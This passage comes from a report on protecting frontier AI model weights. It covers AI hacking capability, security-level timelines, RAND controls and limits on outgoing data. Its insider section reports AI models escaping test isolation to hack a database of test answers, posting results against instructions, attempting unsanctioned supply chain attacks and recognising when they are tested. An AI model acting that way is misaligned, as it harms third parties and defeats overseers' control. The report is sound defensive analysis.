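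Irregular also found almost no improvement in evading detection. Astra succeeded in 52% of those tests and Sol in 51%. A developer that watches its network closely may therefore still catch an AI-driven attack, but it has to act quickly, because the fastest run on Zero Energy could have started at midnight and finished before the day shift arrived.

### When weaker groups get the same tools

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said it expected advanced AI hacking abilities to reach the public within the year, even though AI companies were restricting access to them. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*. The statement cited no secret evidence, so it shows what the agencies believed but adds no measurement to AISI's.

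The following month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

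The open models had caught up only with models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether they will match the later jumps. Distillation could help them do so if the companies that use it publish the resulting weights. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects open-weight models to become able to solve something like Zero Energy during 2027.

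Once that happens, a single criminal can run such an attack without stealing a model or jailbreaking one. The developer will still have better models than the criminal, but a capable state may have its own unreleased models. Anyone setting security requirements for a frontier developer should therefore assume that OC1 to OC3 attackers use the best open-weight model available at the time, with its refusals removed, and that OC4 and OC5 attackers have models closer to the frontier.

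### Why repair lags behind discovery

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Meserole notes that Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 zero-days in widely used open-source software by August 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give trusted defenders early access to their strongest cyber tools. Models can also write and test fixes, sort through security alerts, and rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common flaws.

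Guo and colleagues still argue that attackers will gain more from AI in the short term. They found that AI had mostly helped defenders detect threats and handle alerts, and that few organisations used it to prioritise or fix flaws. Defenders have to close every route that matters, because attackers need only one that works. They expect that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if they test models earlier, get access before attackers do and build software to be secure from the start.

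Repair takes longer than discovery because more people have to act. A model can find a flaw in a private copy of the software in hours. The vendor then has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Every customer then has to install the fix. If AI raises the number of flaws found each week from 10 to 50, and the vendor raises its repairs from 10 to 20, the backlog grows by 30 a week, or more than 1,500 in a year. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find out what was wrong and attack customers who haven't updated.

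The NCSC now advises organisations to update systems exposed to the internet within hours. RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows two days for critical updates on staff devices. These cover different machines, but two days looks long for either when an attacker can turn a published fix into an exploit overnight.

An AI developer is in a better position than most defenders. It can use its newest model to look for flaws in its own code before outsiders have access to the model, and it can remove software from the machines that hold the weights. But it can't repair other companies' products, and red-teamers got into Anthropic's chat system through flaws in such products. Until a vendor releases a fix, the developer can only isolate the product or switch it off.

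### The AI system as an insider

Developers now give AI agents much of the access that makes a human insider dangerous. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. A dishonest employee could direct an agent to copy the weights, or the agent could break the rules on its own while trying to finish a task.

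The usual protections against insiders work differently for an AI agent. Background checks for debts and the threat of a ruined career don't apply to it, but the developer can record every command it runs and test it thousands of times before trusting it. The main difficulty is that copies of a model tend to fail in the same way. If two copies of the same model give the two approvals required to copy the weights, whatever fools one will probably fool the other, so at least one approval should come from a person.

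In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on cyber tasks with their guardrails removed. The models escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database that contained the answers to the test. OpenAI later said Astra, its next model, wasn't involved.

The models attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to do well on a test. Nobody had told them to attack it, and they had no evident interest in harming it. An agent may attack anything that seems useful for its task, so a developer can't work out which systems are at risk just by asking what a spy would want. OpenAI had removed the guardrails for the test, so it was relying heavily on the isolation, which failed.

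Other incidents suggest that the breach was more than one company's bad luck. OpenAI had told another unreleased model to keep its test results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and then resumed using it internally. During a routine cyber test at AISI, agents acted without permission against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply chain attack.

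Evidence conflicts on whether newer models are safer in this respect. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better in everyday work and worse when asked to hack. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are less certain because a model may recognise that it is being tested. The attack simulations deserve more weight in security planning, because several of the known escapes happened during cyber tests.

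None of these accounts reports a model copying its own weights to an outside machine, although researchers at the leading companies are working to prevent this, according to Transformer. Egress limits work against an AI insider as they do against any other thief, provided the agent can't change them. The same goes for monitoring, which should run on machines the agent can't reach.

A developer should contain a test as if a skilled intruder were already inside. It needs to cut the test machines off from the weight storage, staff credentials and the internet. This matters most for a new model, because the developer is running the test to find out how capable it is.

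### The warning about encryption

In 2025 Guo and colleagues excluded the discovery of flaws in cryptographic protocols from their review because they considered it beyond AI's abilities. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in encryption systems now in use, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA called the threat significant and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move to stronger standards faster.

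A joint statement by the NSA and two other US government bodies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Officials haven't disclosed what the companies found. Head Topics' *NSA Warning* reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is vulnerable. These are public-key methods, which let two computers set up a secret key without already sharing one and let a program check who signed a file. Prince's advice is a precaution and doesn't confirm what the weakness is.

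If the problem is limited to public-key methods, stored weights are in less danger than people might think from the headlines, because systems normally encrypt large files with a different kind of cipher that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. But they often use public-key methods to send that key to another machine, so an attacker who had recorded the whole exchange could recover the key and decrypt the file.

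Intelligence services already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains. Model weights are a poor target for this because the attacker has to record terabytes and the model loses value while the attacker waits. Messages about research methods are much smaller, and some of the ideas in them stay valuable for years.

Forged signatures would be more dangerous for the weights. Computers use signatures to check that a software update is genuine, and confidential computing uses them to prove that a chip is running only approved code. An attacker who could forge them might get malicious code accepted by the hardware meant to keep the weights secret. Recorded traffic wouldn't help an attacker forge signatures, so the developer has until forgery becomes practical to replace the vulnerable signature methods.

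The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, are meant to resist both ordinary and future quantum computers, but they may need replacing too. In the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a method that a quantum computer could use against post-quantum encryption, although experts who reviewed it consider the threat largely hypothetical for now. A developer should therefore list every place where public-key methods protect its weights, and make sure it can change those methods without replacing the hardware. Where it can't, it should isolate and monitor the systems, as the NSA advises for those that nobody can fix immediately.

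## Estimating what will be needed by 2028 or 2029

Some defences, such as a shielded building or a new security feature in an AI chip, take years to put in place. Anyone who sets a requirement for 2028 or 2029 therefore has to estimate now what the models and attackers of those years will be like. One method is to forecast when a model will cross a capability threshold and who could attack the developer by then. Subtracting from that date the time needed to build the matching defences gives the latest date on which the developer can start.

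### Working back from the threshold

Suppose a model crosses the threshold at date T. If the slowest item takes L months to prepare, and the developer needs another A months to switch on the prepared defences, work has to start by T − L − A. For example, if the model crosses the threshold in January 2029, the slowest item takes two years and activation takes six months, work has to start by July 2026.

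Attackers determine the level, and therefore which items the developer has to prepare, even though they don't appear in the formula. Their abilities in 2029 are hard to predict. If the length of cyber task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it will grow about 40-fold between December 2026 and January 2029. At AISI's older estimate of eight months, it will grow about ninefold. This uncertainty matters most for the choice between SL3 and SL4, because better tools may give criminals methods that only states had before. It matters less for SL5, because a developer preparing for that level already assumes an attacker years ahead of public knowledge.

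Activation time is the easiest input to estimate, because developers can set a target for it. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit effort involving security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of activation within six months of the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the target as three to six months. Preparation takes much longer. For example, large power transformers take about 80 to 210 weeks to be delivered, according to Jhaveri's *The AI data center bill of materials*.

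| Input | Range | Shift in the latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold date | Early 2027 to January 2031 | About four years |
| Delivery of large transformers | 80 to 210 weeks | Two and a half years |
| Activation time | Three to six months | Three months |

Anthropic considers early 2027 the earliest plausible date for automated research, and January 2031 is an assumed slower case. Even with this fairly narrow range, the threshold date affects the answer more than any other input, and it has the weakest evidence.

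### How far forecasts of AI progress differ

Most of the estimates use the same threshold, AI that can do AI research largely by itself. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. In a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Lisa Thiergart said human-level AI might be less than two years away.

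These dates are close together, but they come from companies that build the models and from people working to secure them. Many other researchers expect human-level AI to take decades. The dates also describe different things. Anthropic's is the early end of its plausible range, and OpenAI's is an expectation. The theft of an automated researcher that still needs people to choose its projects would be less dangerous than the theft of a system that could replace the whole research staff.

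A single date is therefore a poor basis for a requirement. Suppose a reviewer estimates a 15% chance that a model will cross the threshold by the end of 2027, a 35% chance by January 2029 and a 60% chance by January 2031. Defences ready at the end of 2027 would have an 85% chance of being in time, compared with 65% for January 2029 and 40% for January 2031. A reviewer who plans for the median date accepts a 50% chance of being late, which is a large risk if a theft would do great harm.

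### The AI 2027 security forecast

The most detailed dated forecast is Dean's from April 2025, part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over nearly all AI research during 2027. Dean divides RAND's scale into one set of levels for weights and another for secrets, meaning recent algorithmic insights. A company meets a secrets level if it has a 95% chance of preventing the class of attacker that level is meant to stop from taking more than one kilobyte of its ten most valuable kilobytes of information from the past month. One kilobyte is about a paragraph of text.

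Dean's forecast for the leading American company is:

| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights level | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Secrets level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff with access to much of the most valuable recent information | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Dean argues that companies have little reason to improve security in 2025, because free models are close behind and broad access to the weights helps their researchers. In Dean's scenario, their models begin to speed up AI research in 2026 and their lead over China becomes more valuable, so they restrict the fast connections out of their data centres and reach level 3 security for weights. China still steals a frontier model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and makes security a top priority, and the company goes from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months.

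The time needed to steal a model also depends on its file size. Dean expects frontier models to reach ten terabytes in April 2027 and then shrink to five by December as research methods improve. An attacker limited to the same rate of copying would then need only half as long to steal a far more valuable model.

Secrets take longer to protect in this scenario because the company can't reduce the number of people with access until AI does most of the research. Dean still expects one spy or coerced employee among the last 200 people with access. His table dates level 5 for secrets to December 2027, but his text dates it to 2028, after another three to six months of work.

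The date for the weights depends heavily on the scenario. In January 2025 Dean polled ten people at a security forecasting session. They gave a 41.5% chance that Stargate, OpenAI's planned large computing cluster, or one of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted this upwards because his scenario assumes faster AI progress and more government involvement. A reviewer who doubts either assumption should expect SL5 later than December 2027.

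In an earlier poll, from November 2024, most of the 27 workshop participants also doubted that SL5 could be reached quickly. Fifteen disagreed and six agreed that achieving it across a whole frontier project would take less than six months if the government made AI security its top defence priority, with more than $100 billion to spend. Twenty-one thought that a state would most likely steal a frontier model from an American company before 2030. These polls covered small groups of people who had chosen to attend events on AI security, so their answers may be more pessimistic than those of security professionals in general.

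### The forecast after 20 months

Dean's forecast for the weights has held up fairly well so far. He used fractional levels and expected the leading American company to be at 3.3 in December 2026. The unverified ratings that Daily Sabah reported that month put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below 3. The forecast and the ratings are not fully comparable, because Dean requires a 95% chance of stopping the attacker and RAND doesn't, so a company could meet RAND's definition of SL3 and still fall short of Dean's level 3.

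Dean's forecast of AI hacking doesn't look too fast either. He expected AI in December 2026 to solve half of the hacking tasks that each take five top professionals five hours, or 25 hours of work. Seven months before that date, Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 20-hour attack on an undefended network in six of ten attempts. But Dean's measure covers all kinds of hacking tasks and limits how much the AI may cost.

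The parts of the forecast that matter most for a 2029 requirement are still untested. Dean has a company climbing two levels in a year, but the recent record suggests a slower pace. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2. If the leading ones are now at about SL3, one level took them roughly 19 months. Two more levels at that pace would take until early 2030. To match Dean's 12 months, developers would have to move about three times as fast, even though the upper levels are harder because they need new hardware and buildings.

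### Two plans to have SL5 ready

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It plans mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating its AI research and whose models would be worth more for that research than for sale to customers. The task force's first draft standard, from March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare.

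The Task Force's target date has varied. In May 2025 Thiergart spoke of having the option within three years, and said the infrastructure work needed to happen within one or two years. She thought the effort was probably about three years late. The Foresight Institute's 2026 profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, gives the aim as protection against state attacks by 2028.

The date is best read as a target for readiness, because the Task Force doesn't show that SL5 won't be needed sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the project, says that on the default path SL5 will probably come after automated AI research. If AI research were automated in early 2027, an SL5 option available in 2028 or 2029 would be one to almost three years late.

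*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay Sella Nevo wrote around mid-2025, proposes a two-to-three-year national effort led by the US government and coordinated from the White House. Nevo, the first author of RAND's study of weight security, doubts that competing companies will invest enough on their own.

The sprint would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared security operations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund better ways to prove that software is secure. Other agencies would release anti-tamper technology to chip companies, help screen staff, and map the supply chain for parts a hostile state could interfere with. Government teams would attack important AI systems every three months, using the methods of a capable state.

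Nevo wants the government to build the secure data centres in stages, starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. Full-scale sites would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and operate them with private partners, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

A sprint that began in December 2026 would end between December 2028 and December 2029. If activation then took six months, SL5 would be working between June 2029 and June 2030, so even a two-year sprint would miss January 2029.

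Nevo and Thiergart both want government help, but Thiergart considers government security clearances too slow for the AI industry and notes that many of its technical staff aren't US citizens. Thiergart proposes private vetting instead, but leaves open whether that can be good enough for SL5. If it can't, the developer will have to wait for the government to clear its staff or create a new process, and any schedule that assumes private vetting will be too optimistic.

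### The case for stopping at SL4

For models that automate AI research, Anthropic and Google recommend SL4, one level below the Task Force's target. They therefore disagree with the Task Force more about the attackers and what developers can achieve than about how capable the models will be.

SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation. Anthropic addresses this by basing the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights, so if the most capable states all joined the regime and kept to it, SL4 could be enough against everyone else. Without such an agreement, SL4 would leave the model exposed to the states with the most reason to steal it.

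The case for SL4 is stronger on feasibility. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks, which SL5 depends on, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security to see how much that security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It hadn't focused on physical security to the same standard, so this was some way from SL5. If the dangerous model arrives in 2028, a developer that can reach SL4 that year or SL5 in 2030 may be right to choose SL4, provided it then keeps working on SL5.

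Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. That is up to half a year after the earliest date when it thinks research automation is plausible. It hasn't said that those improvements would bring it to SL4.

Another proposal is to give extra protection only to the most dangerous models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, argues that if a developer has internal models that are riskier than its best public one, it should now defend them against at least OC4 attackers. Such models may have no safeguards, or may have access to the systems that train their successors. Applying SL4 to a few models is much more realistic than applying it to a service with millions of users, but the developer has to know which internal models it has and test them all.

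The case for SL3 is weaker. Some of RAND's experts thought it would stop every attacker, but none of the estimates that give a date treats it as enough for a model that can automate AI research.

| Source | Date | Level, and by when | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | April 2025 | Level 5 for weights by December 2027; for secrets by then or in 2028 | AI automates research in 2027; China steals a model; the US government intervenes |
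| Thiergart | May 2025 | SL5 available within three years | Human-level AI may be very near; companies and government cooperate |
| Nevo | Around mid-2025 | SL5 available after a sprint of two to three years | The US government leads and pays for much of it |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, active within six months | A developer nears automated research; states make it a top priority |
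| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Spring 2026 | Protection against at least OC4, starting now | Applies to the riskiest internal models |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Roughly SL4 when AI automates research, plausibly from early 2027 | Industry-wide recommendation; leaves out attackers bound by a credible safety regime |

Averaging the dates would make no sense because only Dean predicts that a company will reach SL5 by a particular date. The Task Force and Nevo describe what they want to make possible, and Anthropic describes what the industry should do.

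### A schedule for January 2029

Suppose a reviewer decides that a model will need SL5 from 1 January 2029. If activation takes six months, the buildings, hardware and vetted staff have to be ready by 1 July 2028. If the developer also needs six months to install and test the equipment, it has to have the equipment on site by 1 January 2028, while builders are still finishing the rest of the facility.

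The delivery times for transformers, switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects the power supply) and AI servers are from Jhaveri, who gives them as rough industry figures. The other times are assumptions. Thiergart and colleagues say that secure buildings and chip features take years, but don't give figures in months. Chip makers have to include the features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

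| Item | Time needed | Latest start for January 2029 | Latest start for January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with new security features | 2 to 3 years (assumed) | January 2025 to January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Large power transformers | 80 to 210 weeks | December 2023 to June 2026 | December 2025 to June 2028 |
| Shielded building | 2 years (assumed) | July 2026 | July 2028 |
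| Switchgear | 45 to 80 weeks | June 2026 to February 2027 | June 2028 to February 2029 |
| Vetted and trained staff | 1 year (assumed) | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| AI servers of an existing design | 8 to 16 weeks | September to November 2027 | September to November 2029 |

A developer that starts from nothing in December 2026 is too late to have a new site ready by January 2029. It is five months late for the building, about six months late for the transformers even at the fastest delivery, and at least 11 months late for the chips. It can still get the switchgear in time if delivery takes no more than about 56 weeks, and it has until mid-2027 to begin vetting staff.

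If this developer started all the work in December 2026, the building would be ready in December 2028. Chips with the new features would arrive that month at the earliest, and the developer would then need six months to install them and another six to activate SL5. The earliest realistic date is therefore December 2029, the end of the Task Force's window. If the chips take three years, the date slips to December 2030, and with the slowest transformer deliveries, it slips to December 2031.

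However, a developer that already has a data centre with enough power, or has transformers on order, can remove the slowest delivery from its schedule. It would then have to retrofit the building, but IAPS warns that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start. Some features have to be included then. As of December 2026, a developer planning a new data centre should therefore decide now whether it might ever need SL5 there.

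The developer can also limit how much it puts in the secure facility. Only the models it designates as needing SL5 have to be there, so a small site for running one model internally might be enough at first. Nevo suggests using pilot sites as emergency protection for a model whose danger becomes clear only after training. The new chip features are harder to do without. Thiergart and colleagues suggest restricting the chips to small, verified programs that can't leak data even in combination. This wouldn't need the chip maker's cooperation, but it might be complicated to run.

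A government could speed some of this up by clearing staff faster or giving the developer priority over other customers for electrical equipment. Dean's figure of 12 months to go from level 3 to level 5 would allow a start as late as January 2028. But he assumes a top-priority effort and AI systems that are already superhuman at cybersecurity. A developer that plans around his figure is relying on help it may not get.

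Even a fully prepared developer has to start activating SL5 by 1 July 2028 to have it working on 1 January 2029, probably before the dangerous model exists. If it waits until tests show the model has crossed the threshold, it has to leave the model unused for six months or run it with weaker protection. The trigger for activation should therefore be a forecast or an early warning sign, such as a clear acceleration in the company's own research.

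### If the threshold comes two years later

Moving the threshold to January 2031 delays every date in the schedule by two years, but some of the work would still be urgent. The developer could wait until mid-2028 to start on the building and until mid-2029 to vet staff. It would still have to agree on chip features with a manufacturer between January 2027 and January 2028. If transformers took 210 weeks, it should have ordered them in December 2025.

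The first steps are therefore almost the same in both cases. In December 2026 the developer should be talking to chip makers, securing a power supply and choosing a site that it could later shield. A reviewer can require these steps without deciding whether automated research will arrive in 2029 or 2031. The forecasts matter much more for the next decision, which is whether to pay for the full facility.

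### Paying for an option that may never be used

Nevo and the Task Force both argue for preparing SL5 as an option. The developer pays early for the items that take a long time to put in place, but accepts SL5's daily restrictions only if a model turns out to need them. Nevo stresses that having the option doesn't by itself slow AI progress. Without the option, a developer whose model suddenly became a top target would have to stop using the model for a year or more, or keep using it while a state tried to steal it.

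Roughly, the option is worth having if p × m × d exceeds its cost, where p is the chance that the developer will need SL5, m is the number of months of exposure or delay that preparation saves, and d is the damage per month. Suppose the early steps cost $2 billion, there is a 30% chance of needing SL5, and preparation saves 18 months. The option pays off if the damage would exceed about $370 million a month. For a $20 billion facility, the damage would have to exceed about $3.7 billion a month, or half that if the developer could recover half the cost by using the buildings and chips for other work.

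Such figures support developing the facility in stages, with design work, chip features and a pilot site before full-scale construction. But each year spent waiting for better forecasts delays the facility by a year. A reviewer who thinks the threshold could be reached by 2029 should be willing to approve construction on weaker evidence than one who expects it in the late 2030s.

If SL5 is never needed, much of the spending will still have been useful. Nevo points out that each of his measures would improve security on its own, and a building designed to withstand top-priority operations also helps against ordinary spies and criminals. But shielding adds little for most customers, and chips bought in 2028 will be outdated by 2031. Keeping the option of SL5 open also costs money, because under the draft standard the developer has to rescreen staff with the most sensitive access every 13 months,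 whether or not it has activated SL5.

Preparation also takes resources from more immediate security work. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for its isolated-network project from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted to use the same resources for general hardening. That was probably sensible for a company at around SL3, because an attacker could exploit its existing weaknesses immediately. The option can slow other security work unless the developer hires more people, though Nevo may be right that it doesn't slow AI progress.

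A developer may also prepare the option and then decline to use it. In Dean's poll of 27 people, 17 thought that no company would successfully adopt SL5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. The pressure not to activate would be greatest when research was moving fastest, because a week of disruption would then set research back the most. Whoever requires the option should settle in advance what evidence triggers activation and who decides, and those deciding should include someone who doesn't profit from delay.

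## Reaching level 3 within a year

A developer can reach SL3 mostly by changing its software and the way its staff work, whereas SL5 depends on buildings and chips that take years to obtain. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is a standard of 262 security controls for protecting weights against organised criminals and insiders. RAND published it on 25 August and designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. A developer that began in December 2026 would finish between June and December 2027.

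### From a description to 262 controls

Under RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3, a developer should keep the weights in a few centrally managed places, but a developer and a reviewer could disagree about how many places count as "a few". The new standard splits the work into measures that a reviewer can check one at a time.

RAND adapted the controls from the US government's general catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). The catalogue covers threats from foreign intelligence services to natural disasters, and NIST expects each organisation to customise it. NIST considers both how strong a protection is and how confident anyone can be that it works, so a reviewer needs evidence such as logs and test results as well as a description of the protection.

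Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. The dual authorisation control, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose which ones. An AI developer could choose payroll changes, leave out copying the weights, and still satisfy the control. A standard written for weights can specify these actions for every developer.

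The SL5 Task Force also wrote its draft standard as an overlay on NIST's controls. MATS, an AI safety research programme, gives two reasons for this approach. Organisations that already use NIST's controls can adopt the new ones more easily, and they can see exactly what differs from the rules they already follow. Both reasons also apply to SL3.

RAND's SL3 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. In the 2024 scores, criminals and insiders scored above the minimum on about 29 of 38 vectors, so the new list is about the expected length. The list still omits some methods, and a developer with all 262 controls in place shouldn't assume it is protected against those.

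A numbered control can still be hard to check. In a separate RAND guide to AI security, control MW.ACA-1 is to encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorised personnel. A developer that had authorised 2,000 people could claim to comply. To be checkable, the control also needs a maximum number of authorised people, a rule for authorising them, and a record of who opened the file.

### Five controls applied to weights

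The table lists five controls from NIST's catalogue that matter for protecting model weights. The last column gives invented examples of how a reviewer could make each control specific.

| NIST control | What the organisation must do | Example of a specific version |
|---|---|---|
| CM-12, information location | Record where chosen information is kept and who can reach it | List every copy of the weights with a named owner, and update the list within a day of any change |
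| AC-6, least privilege | Give people and programs only the access their tasks need | End each person's access after 90 days unless a manager renews it and gives a reason |
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Require two authorised people to approve chosen actions | Require two approvals for every copy or export, neither from the person who asked |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Stop data from leaving without permission, and test this regularly | Have testers try to send out a dummy file every three months |
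| CA-8, penetration testing | Attack chosen systems at set intervals | Give an outside team an ordinary researcher's account twice a year |

A reviewer could check most of these in an afternoon by asking for the list, the renewal records or the last test report. Checking whether the list is complete or the approvals are genuine would take longer.

### Whether a year is enough

To introduce 262 controls in a year, a developer has to complete about 22 a month, or 44 a month to finish in six months. Some controls only require changing a setting, while others require researchers to give up tools they use every day. Nobody has had time to test RAND's estimate, because even a developer that started on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027.

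RAND's earlier estimate gives some reason for doubt. In May 2024 RAND named seven measures that frontier developers should prioritise and judged all of them feasible within a year, though none was widely in place. The unverified ratings in Daily Sabah still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026. The work may have been harder than RAND thought, or the companies may have put other things first. To learn which explanation applies to a particular developer, a reviewer should ask every month which controls it has finished, instead of waiting for the final date.

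### The order of work

RAND's seven priorities in 2024 were to centralise the copies of the model weights, reduce the number of people with access, harden the interfaces, hire outside testers, add layers of defence, set up a programme against insider threats, and use confidential computing. The developer still has to choose the order, and a sensible one is to find every copy, centralise the copies, cut the number of people with access, require two approvals, narrow the interfaces, monitor, and then test.

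Each step makes the next one more useful. A developer can't centralise copies it hasn't found, and an approval rule on the main store achieves little while researchers can open a copy somewhere else. Cutting the number of people with access before introducing approvals also reduces opportunities for collusion. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs who could approve each other's requests, while a group of 20 contains only 190.

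The steps can overlap. The developer should turn on logging on the first day, because the logs will help it find copies. It should also run a small test after each step, since a flaw in the central store is easier to fix before everyone depends on it.

### Finding and centralising the copies

The search for model weights has to include backups, old checkpoints, fine-tuned and compressed versions, and copies at cloud companies. It usually fails because the security team searches only the systems it knows about. The team can compare its list of systems with storage bills and records of large transfers, which may reveal a machine that nobody mentioned.

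Two separate searches also give a rough estimate of how many copies remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 40 copies and another finds 36, with 30 copies on both lists. The second team found 30 of the first team's 40, or 75%. If its 36 copies are also 75% of the total, there are 48 copies. The teams have found 46 between them, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kind of place, such as a supplier's backups.

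The developer then moves the copies it needs into a few controlled stores and deletes the rest. This step fails when these stores are slow or awkward to use and researchers go back to making their own copies. Repeated searches will then keep finding new copies. Centralising also makes each remaining store more valuable to a thief, so the developer shouldn't stop here.

### Fewer people and two approvals

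A developer can shorten its official access list without reducing the number of people and programs that could get the weights. If the list has 40 names, but 15 other administrators can add themselves to it and ten automated programs can read the files, the real number is 65. Testers can find such indirect routes by starting from an administrator's account and seeing what they can reach. The list also tends to grow back, so the developer should track the real number every month.

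A rule that requires two approvals to copy or export the weights, or to change who can access them, fails if colleagues approve everything they see or if one person controls both approving accounts. Approvals within seconds and months without a refusal are warning signs. The security team can test the rule by submitting 20 requests that staff should refuse. If staff approve 15 of them, the approval step stops only a quarter of bad requests.

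Emergency access needs the same attention. Most companies keep a way to bypass the approval system in case it breaks down, and an attacker will look for it. If staff use the bypass every week, it has become a routine way to reach the weights with only one approval, and the developer should either fix the approval system or guard the bypass just as strictly.

### Narrower interfaces

Most work on a model doesn't require reading the whole file, so the developer can give researchers tools that run the model, take approved measurements and return only the results.

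This step fails if the interface accepts any code a researcher writes, because the code can return the weights. It can also fail if a forgotten debugging feature copies the machine's memory to a file. Testers can load a dummy model behind the interface and try to extract its weights. The developer should also count exceptions. If a third of the researchers have permission to bypass the interface after six months, it doesn't do what they need, and most of the risk remains.

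### How a cap on outgoing data buys time

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave, which slows down a thief who has got past the other controls. A two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about 18.5 days at ten megabits per second.

Attackers may be able to compress the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing weights stored at 16 bits each by a factor of 16. The two-terabyte file in the example also uses 16 bits per weight, so the same ratio would shrink it to 125 gigabytes.

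| Limit on all outgoing data | Full file | After 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days |

The evidence for a ratio of 16 is thin. Brown and colleagues measured it on a model with 1.5 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. The compressed version used 1.15 bits per weight, which is closer to a ratio of 14, and lost 1.6 percentage points on a general knowledge test. A model with seven billion weights lost much more at a ratio of about 10, falling from 70.5% to 48.5%, though the conditions of the two experiments differed.

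Brown and colleagues also found signs that larger models may be easier to compress. They suggest ratios above 100 but didn't fully test the resulting models. Some developers already run their models at half or a quarter of the original size, which leaves an attacker less to gain from compressing them further. RAND earlier advised setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than the file. Planning for a ratio of 16 is modestly stricter, and a developer with a very valuable model might plan for more.

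The extra time helps only if somebody notices the theft. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too, with days in place of operations. A developer with a 5% chance of noticing each day would notice an 18.5-day theft about 61% of the time, but a 28-hour theft only about 6% of the time. Brown and colleagues assume a careful attacker and a daily chance of just 0.1%, which gives the developer less than a 2% chance of noticing even an 18.5-day theft.

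To choose a limit on outgoing data, the developer can divide the compressed file size by the time it needs to notice and stop a theft. If it wants 30 days and assumes that the file shrinks to 125 gigabytes, the limit is about 0.39 megabits per second.

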